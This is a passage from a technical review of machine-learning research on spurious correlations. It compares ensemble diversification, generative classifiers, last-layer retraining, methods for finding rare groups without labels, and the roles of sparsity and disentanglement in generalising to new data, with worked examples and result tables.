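Averaging alone accounts for most of the improvement, since WiSE-FT is 4.9 points better than the original CLIP on the five other sets, and BANG adds 1.9 points. Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result as with BANG by shrinking the weights of the ordinary copy before averaging. This suggests that the extra 1.9 points come mainly from the lower confidence of BANG's copy, though some could come from that copy being better.

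### Disagreement on hard training examples

If all networks prefer the same feature, something has to make them differ. In Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), Rubinstein and colleagues use D-BAT's penalty on hard training examples, so they need no separate unlabelled data. The weight of the penalty on example n is

αₙ = ℓₙ / ℓ̄²,

where ℓₙ is the loss of the models' combined prediction on that example and ℓ̄ is the average loss in the current batch. An example with twice the average loss has a weight of 1 when ℓ̄ is 2, early in training, and a weight of 4 once ℓ̄ has fallen to 0.5. The pressure to disagree is therefore weak while the predictions are still poor, and it is always strongest on the hardest examples.

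SED applies the penalty to only one random pair of models at each step. With five models, this cut the time for one pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53. Rubinstein and colleagues also saved computation by starting from a large pretrained network and training only its last two layers. The table gives the accuracy of the averaged predictions. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of objects, and the last column gives accuracy on heavily corrupted photographs.

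| Models | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 37.9% | 44.7% | 38.5% |
| 5, trained independently | 85.4% | 39.9% | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| 5, with DivDis | 85.1% | 36.3% | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| 5, with D-BAT | 85.1% | 37.8% | 45.2% | 40.3% |
| 5, with SED | 85.3% | 43.0% | 48.7% | 40.7% |
| 50, trained with varied settings | 85.5% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 39.0% |
| 50, with SED | 83.6% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 39.3% |

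With five models, SED scored about 5 points higher than a single model on ImageNet-A and 4 points higher on ImageNet-R, and did almost as well on ordinary ImageNet images. With fifty models, it gained far more on both sets but lost 1.8 points on ordinary images.

The gain came from combining the models. The best of the five SED models, picked by test accuracy, reached only 38.3% on ImageNet-A and 45.3% on ImageNet-R. On Waterbirds, picking the best model by test accuracy worked better than combining, although nobody could do this in practice. The best of four SED models reached 83.5% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 80.6% for their average. For DivDis, the figures were 87.2% and 78.3%. This fits the theory of Lin and colleagues, because Waterbirds has one dominant spurious feature, the background, and errors from a single feature cannot cancel.

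The benefit also depended on the starting network. When Rubinstein and colleagues used a small ResNet and trained only its last layer, SED did no better on the shifted test sets than independent training.

More basically, the training data may contain no suitable hard examples. No red square or blue circle is harder than the rest, and disagreement about red squares cannot separate shape from colour. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* raises a similar objection to older methods that give extra weight to earlier models' mistakes. Earlier models make no mistakes on the digit-and-photograph images, so these methods are likely to find further spurious correlations.

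### One model that uses many features

A single model can also be trained to use many features. An ordinary classifier estimates P(y | x), the probability of the label given the input, and can stop learning once one feature predicts the label well. A generative classifier learns P(x | y), the probability of the whole input given the label, and picks the label with the highest P(x | y) P(y). If the features are independent given the label, log P(x | y) is a sum with one term for each feature, so every feature contributes to the decision, much as it would in an average of classifiers.

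In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) build such classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. They add noise to the image, have the model estimate that noise once for each possible label, and pick the label that gives the smallest error. For text, they put a marker for each label in turn before the passage and pick the label for which the model assigns the passage the highest probability.

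They compared this with ordinary training and three methods designed to counter spurious features. They trained all the models from scratch and tuned them without group labels.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Best of the three other methods | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
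| FMoW (satellite images), worst region in a later period | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five datasets, though its lead on CelebA was only half a point. On familiar data, it did better than ordinary training on Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and FMoW, but on CivilComments its accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training.

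Li and colleagues attribute the gains to a steadier learning signal. In an ordinary classifier for CivilComments, the gradients from examples that fit the spurious correlation soon shrank almost to zero, while in the generative classifier they did not. Training an ordinary classifier to also model the text did not help. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without the extra task and 61.4% for a generative classifier of the same size and design.

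They also studied a simple generative classifier called linear discriminant analysis. If the features are independent given the label, it gives each one the weight

(difference between the two class averages) / (variance within a class).

Suppose the label y is either +1 or −1. The core feature equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the spurious feature equals y in 90% of examples and −y in the rest. The core feature's weight is 2 / 0.0225, or about 89. The spurious feature's class averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4. If the standard deviation of the core feature's noise rises to 0.6, its weight drops to about 5.6, and the two features count almost equally. Li and colleagues found that the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one at that noise level, on both familiar and shifted data.

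The same formula implies that the classifier will rely mainly on the spurious feature when the groups that break the correlation are missing from training. As the spurious correlation approaches 100%, the feature's variance within each class approaches zero and its weight grows without limit, so it outweighs a core feature that is even slightly noisy. Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments do not test this case, because their training sets include examples that break the correlation. The new hospital in Camelyon17 is at least an unseen attribute value, and the gain there was 12.5 points.

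A generative classifier also has to evaluate every input once for each label, and a diffusion model has to repeat this for many samples of noise. Li and colleagues say this currently takes too much computation to be practical.

### Forced diversity in strong ensembles

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, argue that making strong networks differ usually makes their ensemble worse. They start from an identity:

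loss of the averaged prediction = average loss of the members − diversity.

Diversity here measures how much the ensemble members' predictions differ, and it is zero when they all make the same prediction. Increasing diversity lowers the ensemble's loss only if the gain in diversity is larger than any increase in the members' own loss.

Encouraging diversity can make an ensemble worse when its members are already right and confident. Suppose two networks each give the correct label a probability of 0.9, for a loss of −log 0.9, or 0.11. If a diversity penalty pushes one of them down to 0.5, the members' average loss rises from 0.11 to 0.40. Diversity, which is the average loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction, rises only from 0 to 0.04. The averaged prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so the ensemble's loss rises from 0.11 to 0.36.

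Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles with four penalties that could encourage or discourage diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. The accuracy of an ensemble of three networks on ImageNet fell from 71.5% to 70.2% under the strongest penalty. Most of the examples on which the members came to differ were ones an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly.

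Other sources of diversity helped little more. Mixing network designs gave slightly better ensembles than repeating one design, as long as the members were equally good. Choosing stronger members helped far more, even though strong networks tend to agree, and this was also true on shifted test sets. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One* (2026) similarly reports that more varied predictions alone did not improve ensembles of image generators.

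Rubinstein and colleagues also used disagreement among SED's models to detect unusual images. In an extreme case, the five models in the version that best detected corrupted photographs gave five different answers even on ordinary images. That version's accuracy on ordinary images was 1.0%.

The objection has less force against DivDis and D-BAT. Abe and colleagues applied their penalties to the training examples, where strong networks are mostly right, whereas DivDis and D-BAT encourage disagreement on other data, where the networks may all be wrong. Abe and colleagues note that earlier work reports significant gains for large networks when extra data are available. Their shifted test sets contain new or corrupted photographs, and they did not measure accuracy on groups where a spurious correlation fails. Strong networks that share a feature can all be confidently wrong on such a group, in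 which case making them disagree can do little harm to accuracy.

Abe and colleagues say that a better method would have to encourage diversity only where the ensemble would otherwise be wrong. SED's weights are a rough attempt at this. With five models, SED improved a large pretrained network's results on shifted images but made its results on ordinary images 0.1 points worse. Lower confidence may also help, since Abe and colleagues found that forced diversity did less harm to networks trained with label smoothing, one of the two techniques that Lin and colleagues use in BANG.

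## The case that ordinary training already learns the features

Diversification and sparsity across tasks are meant to change which features a network learns. A rival view is that ordinary training usually learns the core feature anyway, and only the last layer, typically a linear head, gives it too little weight. Suppose the representation contains shape s (+1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and colour c (+1 for red, −1 for blue). A head with the score s + 3c gives a blue square 1 − 3 = −2, and so wrongly labels it 0. A head with the score s would classify every object correctly without any change to the representation.

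### Taking the background away

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this diagnosis on Waterbirds. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and then showed it the test birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Training images | Test birds on land or water | Test birds on grey |
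|---|---|---|
| 95% of backgrounds match the bird | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All backgrounds match the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the second row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it did badly on those groups. But on images without backgrounds, it classified birds almost as well as the network trained only on such images.

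### Retraining the last layer

If only the head is at fault, it should be enough to replace the head. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the head and freeze the rest, so that each image becomes a fixed list of numbers (2,048 of them for a ResNet-50).
3. Take held-out images with group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and an equal number from each other group.
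4. Fit a new linear head to this balanced set by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty on the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random selections, and average the ten heads.

In the balanced set, the background carries no information about the bird, so using it would not improve the new head's predictions. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets. For the last column, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the network without the rare groups and used those groups only when retraining the head.

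| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR | DFR, network trained without the rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 66.5% |

DFR did about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets, although group DRO needs group labels for every training example and DFR needs these labels only for a small held-out set. But DFR lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

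Sparsity, imposed by the L1 penalty, plays a modest role here. On Waterbirds the head learns 2,048 weights from about 500 images, so many irrelevant features will fit by chance. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 5.2 points lower on Waterbirds, at 87.7%, and 2.3 points lower on CelebA, at 86.0%. Most of the improvement comes from the balanced data, and the penalty helps the head learn from few examples, as it did in the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues.

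Part of the success on Waterbirds comes from ImageNet, which contains many birds. Features learned from ImageNet alone, with a retrained head, reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy. When the network started from random weights and was trained only on the small Waterbirds training set, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. On CelebA, which is much larger, DFR reached 85.0% without ImageNet.

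Kirichenko and colleagues also returned to images that pair an easy digit with something harder. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a retrained head recovered the harder feature almost perfectly, even for photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit always matched, the head still did well on clothing but not on photographs. The clothing result is limited evidence that the network learned about clothing in training, because a head on a network trained only on digits was 92.1% accurate on clothing, about the same as with the network trained on both. General-purpose edge and shape detectors may explain both clothing results. On photographs, a head on the digit-only network was 61.4% accurate.

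### Do robustness methods learn better features?

DFR can also be used to compare the features that different training methods learn. If a robustness method teaches a network better features, its advantage should remain when every network gets a new head fitted in the same way. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) made this comparison on six image and text datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for group DRO. Retraining the heads changed these to 91.1% and 90%. Across all the datasets, no robustness method beat ordinary training by more than 1–2% once both had new heads. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that group DRO works mainly by finding a good head.

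The choice of network and pretraining mattered far more. On most of the image datasets, the networks with the highest average accuracy on familiar data also had the highest worst-group accuracy after retraining. ConvNeXt, a large modern network, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with ordinary training and a new head. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning, because a ConvNeXt that had never trained on it already reached 94%.

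The robustness methods in this comparison all reweight examples or groups. Izmailov and colleagues left diversification to future work, so their result does not rule out that DivDis or D-BAT could improve the features.

### A new head for a new domain

Waterbirds has a known spurious feature, but the images in many datasets differ in ways that are harder to name, as photographs differ from sketches of the same objects. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether features from ordinary training are good enough for a style, or domain, that was absent from training. They trained a network on some domains, froze it, and "cheated" by fitting a linear head to labelled data that included the new domain. They tested the head on other images from that domain.

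The head trained with access to the new domain beat the best existing methods by about 10–15%. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained with the same access, though on a few domains it fell about 5% short. Training a head this way did not work reliably on features from general pretraining alone, so ordinary training on the task had added something useful.

Nobody has labels from the new domain in the real problem, so Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a way to fit the head without them. Their method, DARE, first rescales the features of each training domain e so that they have unit variance and no correlation with one another. It then finds the head β that minimises

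Σₑ (average loss of βᵀ Σₑ^(−1/2) x in domain e),

where x is an image's features and Σₑ is their covariance matrix. A constraint requires the head to give all labels equal probability at each domain's average features, so a domain's average cannot sway the prediction. For a new domain, DARE rescales with the average of the training domains' adjustments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this head has the lowest worst-case error over a family of new domains. They assume that each domain's features are a linear transformation of shared underlying factors, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. The family allows large changes in any direction in which the training domains' averages already differ, but only limited changes in other directions. For example, if the training domains differ in average brightness, the head learns to ignore brightness, and a much darker domain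 will not affect its predictions. If they all have the same average brightness, the theorem does not cover a large change in brightness. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this limit "a no-free-lunch necessity".

DARE improved accuracy much less than training on labelled examples from the test domain did. It raised average accuracy across four test domains from 66.0% to 69.2% on OfficeHome and from 83.9% to 84.9% on PACS, but did not improve it on VLCS. Ordinary training may well learn the features needed for a new domain, but most of the benefit still depends on seeing labelled examples from that domain.

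### Retraining needs examples that break the correlation

If this diagnosis is right, a learner does not need diversification to discover new features. It could keep one ordinary network and search only among heads, which takes far less compute. But DFR uses held-out data to choose the head instead of searching for one. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested how much this data matters by varying the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately in the training and held-out sets. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

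Hill and colleagues found little sign that, within normal training times, a network squeezes its training examples so tightly around each class average that the head cannot separate core from spurious features. They had first hypothesised that this happens to training examples, while held-out examples stay spread out. Given how little squeezing they found, fitting a new head has no built-in tendency to favour the core feature.

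Step 3 of DFR fails for an unseen group, because the smallest group has no examples and the balanced set is therefore empty. With only red squares and blue circles, shape and colour predict the label equally well, so the new head has the same tie that the L1 penalty could not break. This fits the finding that reweighting methods do not help with attributes absent from training. DivDis also needs labels from the new distribution, but Lee and colleagues found that it can work with far fewer than last-layer retraining needs.

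### When the core feature is learned too weakly

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, accept that ordinary training learns both core and spurious features, but argue that it learns them at different rates. They analyse a small network whose inputs contain a core feature, which disagrees with the label with probability α, and a spurious feature, which disagrees with probability β₁ in one training environment and β₂ in another. They prove that if α is larger than the average of β₁ and β₂, the weight on the spurious feature grows more than the weight on the core feature at every training step.

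While the weights are near zero, each grows at a rate proportional to how much more often its feature agrees with the label than disagrees. With α = 0.25, β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.2, this difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the core feature and, on average, 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 for the spurious one, so the spurious weight starts growing 1.4 times as fast. Training still learns the core feature, which explains why DFR can work, but the feature may remain weak if training is short.

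Adding a robustness penalty after ordinary training may not repair a poorly learned core feature. Chen and colleagues study invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features for which the same head is best in every training environment. In their model, a strong IRM penalty from the start prevents the network from learning either the core feature or the spurious one. If the penalty is added after enough ordinary training, it strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. But if ordinary training has left the core feature too weak, the penalty weakens it further.

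Their remedy is feature augmented training (FeAT), which works in rounds. After each round it divides the training set into examples the current model gets right, Dʳ, and examples it gets wrong, Dᵃ. In round k it trains the network φ with a fresh head wₖ to minimise

(largest loss of wₖ on any set Dᵃ) + λ Σᵢ (loss of the earlier head wᵢ on its set Dʳᵢ).

The left-hand term pushes the network to learn features that would explain its mistakes, while the right-hand term preserves the features that earlier heads use. The final head is the average of all the heads. Chen and colleagues' experiments use a version that needs less computation and retains information from only the latest round.

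They tested FeAT on coloured digits with the values of α and β above, where even a perfect digit classifier can match only 75% of the noisy labels. A head trained with the IRM penalty reached 59.8% on frozen features from ordinary training and 70.6% on FeAT features. Without the penalty, the head got 12.4% on ordinary features and 17.3% on FeAT features, far below chance, because it still relied on colour. Even with richer features, the head still needed a better training method. FeAT also had to be stopped at the right time, because a third round damaged the features from earlier rounds and reduced accuracy on the new distribution from 70.6% to 10.1%.

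On real data, Chen and colleagues tried the same features with group DRO and with DFR:

| Dataset and measure | Group DRO: ordinary → FeAT features | DFR: ordinary → FeAT features |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 76.1% → 80.4% | 95.1% → 95.3% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 69.5% → 71.3% | 77.3% → 77.3% |
| FMoW, worst region | 33.0% → 33.6% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

The DFR figures use extra data, which for Camelyon17 included some of the test hospital's images. With this data, the ordinary features did almost as well as FeAT's, which favours Izmailov and colleagues' view on these datasets. FeAT has an advantage mainly when there is no suitable data for retraining the head. That advantage also depends on the model making mistakes on the training data. If the training set contains only red squares and blue circles, a classifier that uses colour makes no mistakes, so after the first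 round FeAT would have nothing from which to learn shape.

### Finding the rare groups without labels

Group labels are expensive, and several methods try to rebalance the data without them. The simplest is to balance the classes. Blond men are about 1% of CelebA's training images, but making blond and dark-haired people equally common raises their share to about 3%. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Hill and colleagues also examine, balances the classes and also weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave the correct label. With γ at 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Hill and colleagues conclude that both approaches succeed by indirectly balancing the groups, and suggest that neither is likely to outperform DFR, which uses the true group labels.

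The latest methods have reached that ceiling. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHORD, which uses several other pretrained networks to try to find rare-group examples. In each network's representation, CHORD marks the examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. It then shrinks the features in the original network that separate marked from unmarked examples. A misplaced example that now lies nearest its own class probably belongs to a rare group, so CHORD uses it more often when retraining the head.

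CHORD's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR. These differences are too small to show that CHORD is better than DFR, but CHORD used no group labels. The CelebA result is more convincing because CHORD retrains on the validation images, which in Waterbirds are better balanced than the training images. That balance helps any method that uses them. On CelebA, replacing the other networks' markings with random ones lowered worst-group accuracy to 75.3%, so the markings carry information about the groups. On chest X-rays, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4%, close to the 74.5% that group DRO reached with group labels.

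*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the features as well as the head. It splits the training set in half according to how much closer each example lies to its own class's average than to the other class's, and penalises differences in loss between the halves. It also saves the network at several points in training, retrains a head for each copy, and keeps the best. The method needs group labels for the validation set but not for the training set. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same labels.

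One of ProME's control experiments supports the original diagnosis. Two ways of choosing the halves gave worst-group accuracies of 69.0% and 78.9% before the heads were retrained, and both gave between 90% and 91% afterwards.

CHORD can work only if the frozen network has encoded the core feature and some examples lie on the wrong side of their class. If every training example is a red square or a blue circle, a network that relies on colour will put each one near its own class average, so CHORD will have no examples to reweight.

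## Does sparsity separate features, and does separation help on new data?

Retraining a head is easier if the network already represents shape and colour in separate coordinates. The case for sparsity depends on the assumptions that a sparsity penalty can produce such a representation and that the representation then helps on new data, but either assumption can be false.

### Sparse activity can mix features

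In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) ask why individual neurons in the brain often respond to a single property of the world. They reject sparse activity as an explanation, because a sparsity penalty on activity favours what they call "maximal entangling".

An example with coloured shapes shows why. Suppose red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles are equally common. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The rotated code uses u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2.

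| Object | Separated code (s, c) | Rotated code (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Average sum of absolute values | 2 | 1.41 |

In the rotated code, each object activates only one of the two units, so the code is sparser even though both units mix shape with colour. Plotted by their unit activations, the four objects are the corners of a square. Points with the same sum of absolute values form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, so an L1 penalty favours rotating the square until its corners also lie on the axes.

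Whittington and colleagues tested whether sparsity separates features in networks that received a mixture of six independent, uniformly distributed factors and had to predict other mixtures of them. Sparsity penalties of various strengths did not separate the factors. The factors did separate under three combined constraints: units that cannot go below zero, a penalty on squared activity (which they call energy), and a penalty on squared weights. Removing any one of the three left the factors mixed.

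Non-negativity matters because a unit that would otherwise go negative needs a baseline to lift it. A unit for shape alone needs a baseline of 1. The unit u needs 1.41, because it reaches −1.41 for blue circles. With these baselines, the average energy is 4 for the separated code and 6 for the rotated one. In general, if M_jk is the weight of factor k in unit j, the lowest possible energy is

(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σ_{k≠l} |M_jk| |M_jl|,

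where a is the largest value a factor can take, σ² is its variance, and C is the total variance of the units, which the theorem holds fixed. The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no unit responds to more than one factor.

This theorem covers only units that are weighted sums of the factors plus a baseline. A second theorem, for inputs that already mix the factors, originally lacked that assumption and was false. The corrected paper includes a counterexample that splits each mixed unit into a pair, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. The pairs need no baseline, so this mixed code uses half the energy of the best linear code. Splitting separated units in the same way gives a code that needs the same energy, so in this example minimising energy doesn't favour separated units over mixed ones. The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore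 experimental, and includes separation scores on 3D Shapes that were competitive with those of methods designed to separate factors.

### Which quantity is sparse

Lachapelle and colleagues found that sparsity did separate factors, but they penalised the weights of the heads rather than the activity of the representation. To recognise squares, a head needs weights with an L1 norm of 1 on the separated code and 1.41 on the rotated one. The activity has an L1 norm of 2 on the separated code and 1.41 on the rotated one. An L1 penalty therefore favours the separated code when applied to weights and the rotated code when applied to activity.

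Whittington and colleagues also tried sparse weights, without success. But each target in their simulation was a random mixture of all six factors, so every output needed all of them. Lachapelle and colleagues' method also did poorly when every task depended strongly on all six factors. The failure therefore shows how much the method relies on tasks that need few factors, and isn't evidence against it where such tasks exist.

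Which code an L1 penalty on activity favours also depends on how the factors are distributed. Suppose two independent factors are each absent (0) in 90% of inputs and otherwise +1 or −1. The average activity is then 0.2 for the separated code and 0.27 for the rotated one, so the penalty favours separation. For factors of this kind, it favours the rotated code once each factor is present in more than about 59% of inputs.

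Consistent with this, Whittington and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty on activity separated six categories of input, as their own constraints did, when only one category was present at a time. Sparse activity is therefore a reasonable way to look for properties that are usually absent, as sparse autoencoders for language models are meant to do. It works poorly for properties such as size, which every object has to some degree.

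Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Both Whittington and colleagues and Tonnaer, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations*, cite a result by Locatello and colleagues (2019) that disentanglement without labels is impossible unless the data or the model supplies some bias towards it. For example, if two independent factors have bell-curve distributions of equal width, plotting them against each other gives a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Unlabelled data therefore cannot show which axes are the true ones, and a sparsity penalty on activity is the same for every choice of axes.

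None of the assumptions so far helps if two factors never vary separately. With only red squares and blue circles, both non-negative codes in the example have an energy of 4, so the preference for separation disappears. Whittington and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of how rodents represent space. Different units represented locations and objects when the objects moved between environments, but the location units shifted their responses towards the objects when the objects always stayed in the same places.

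### Separated representations and new combinations

Even a perfectly separated representation may not be enough for new combinations of features. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) states the argument that it should be. A network trained on blue things and squares should have no difficulty with a blue square, because each coordinate of the blue square's encoding has a familiar value. Early results were encouraging. In *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), a model trained without some combinations of digit and style, such as a thick 7, could still reconstruct them.

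Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested the argument more systematically in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. They trained models with different degrees of disentanglement and left out combinations in two ways, one harder than the other. They concluded that disentanglement helps with interpretability and, on some tasks, with learning from fewer examples, but is not sufficient for the harder kinds of generalisation. In the most telling test, they replaced the learned encodings with perfectly separated factors and got the same outcome, so imperfect separation cannot fully explain the failure.

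The earlier successes may have come from easier tests. A follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), raises the possibility that previous studies left very few combinations out of training. A network can handle a few missing combinations by interpolating between similar examples, without learning how the factors combine.

A network can learn the wrong rule even when its inputs separate the features perfectly and make the right rule easy to express. Suppose the task is to identify squares. Let s be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle, let c be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and leave only blue squares out of training. The rules s and s × c ("square and red") both label every training example correctly, but they disagree on blue squares. A sparse head that penalises the number of features used would select s here, because s × c uses two features. Adding a sparse head can therefore rule out an error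 that separation alone allows.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) describes how such failures arise in image-generating networks. The networks received separated factors but overwrote them in later layers by memorising training data. Given a new combination, they superimposed memorised states instead of combining the factors. The paper recommends architectures and training data that force a network to render each factor separately.

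Some combinations are also harder to draw than others. A model in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) had difficulty combining a shape with a new rotation if the rotated shape contained new local features, such as edges at unfamiliar angles. It succeeded when rotation changed only the overall arrangement of familiar parts. Even if a network separates shape from rotation, it still needs to have learned the local features that the new image contains.

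Drawing is more demanding than classification, and Tonnaer's thesis separates the two. An encoder turns an image into an encoding, and a decoder turns the encoding back into an image. Tonnaer studied models that represent transformations, such as turning an object, and give each kind of transformation its own part of the encoding, which is called disentanglement. One test used pictures of an arrow and left larger and larger sets of combinations out of the training data. Overall, Tonnaer found that these models generalised poorly to unseen combinations, and that more disentanglement did not help much even in simple settings. But the encodings of unseen combinations often kept the right structure even when the decoder drew the images badly.

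A classifier needs only the encoder, so studies that score reconstructed images may make separation look less useful for classification than it is. Tonnaer's encouraging results, however, came when the training data covered enough of the feature combinations, and even with a good encoding, a classifier can still learn a combined rule such as "square and red".

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), Wiles, Gowal and colleagues compared 19 methods for classification by training more than 85,000 models on artificial images, tumour slides and wildlife photographs. In the training data, attributes were correlated with the label, or some of their values were rare or missing. In the test data, every combination was equally common. Their theoretical argument for representation learning is that an encoding that captures the true factors should not depend on how often each attribute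 value occurred in training. In their experiments, pretraining and data augmentation (adding altered or generated images to the training set) gave large gains in many cases, but no method was best throughout.

One form of augmentation in their framework generates images with a more balanced mix of attributes. This requires a good decoder, so the weakness that Tonnaer found would matter here. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls the link between separating features and generalising to new combinations of them "unclear", and cites several studies that found only limited evidence for it.

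### Networks with few weights

Sparse weights don't necessarily separate features, but they could still help on new data. A large network may have room to memorise the rare examples that break a spurious correlation, while one with fewer weights might have to learn a rule that covers them. Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2023) test this in *REST* by training networks that are sparse from the start. Their method regularly deletes the smallest weights and adds the same number elsewhere, so the connections change but the network stays sparse. It also multiplies the loss by 10 to 80 on examples that break the correlation.

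They used coloured digits, photographs in which most images in a class share one kind of corruption, and faces to be classified as young or old, where most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. The table covers training sets in which only 0.5% of examples break the correlation. The first row is REST's accuracy minus the gains that Zhao and colleagues state. RigL is another method for training sparse networks.

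| Training | Coloured digits | Corrupted photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, implied by the stated gains | 20.0% | 16.8% | 39.8% |
| RigL | 36.3% | 23.5% | 50.0% |
| Dense network in the main comparison | 45.7% | 25.9% | 41.8% |
| REST | 48.3% | 26.7% | 63.5% |

The reported gain on coloured digits is 28.3 points, but the dense network in the main comparison is only 2.6 points behind REST. Zhao and colleagues say they also trained a dense network with the reweighted loss, which probably explains the difference. If so, most of the improvement comes from reweighting, and sparsity adds 2.6 points on digits and 0.8 on photographs.

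Sparsity seems to matter much more on faces. But the test for faces uses only examples that break the correlation, and guessing between the two labels would score 50%. A dense network that relies on gender does worse than that. RigL's 50.0% could mean that the network stopped using gender without learning much about age. REST scores 63.5%, which is better than chance, with only 0.05% of the weights, or about 5,600. These figures use the best density for each dataset, which favours REST.

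An earlier approach, modular risk minimisation (MRM), searches for a robust subnetwork inside a dense one. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, MRM first trains the full network. It then learns a mask m over the weights θ by minimising

(loss of the network with weights m ⊙ θ) + α Σ π,

where ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask, π contains the scores that determine which weights stay, and α sets the pressure to remove weights. Finally, it resets the remaining weights to their starting values and retrains them. In the same comparison, MRM reached 43.5% on the digits, slightly below the dense network, and 53.5% on faces, well above it.

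A network may contain a robust subnetwork that the search cannot identify. If the training data contains only red squares and blue circles, the sparsity penalty would favour whichever of the colour and shape subnetworks needs fewer weights, and that may well be the colour subnetwork.

### Does compressibility cause the robustness?

Sparsity and robustness can also occur together because a third factor causes both. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose that this factor is the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. They trained a ResNet-18 on coloured digits at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.25. Its accuracy on test images without the colour correlation ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% and was generally higher at larger rates. Larger rates also made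 the networks easier to prune. Prunability, the average share of accuracy that survives when between 10% and 90% of the units are removed, ranged from 0.25 to 0.77.

In figures from Barsbey and colleagues, the interventions that made networks easiest to prune did not make them most accurate, although they would be expected to if compressibility caused robustness. Each image pairs a digit with a photograph. The label follows the photograph, and the digit matches the label in 90% of training examples. The last method in the table, adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), searches for solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change.

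| What they varied | Highest accuracy | Highest prunability |
|---|---|---|
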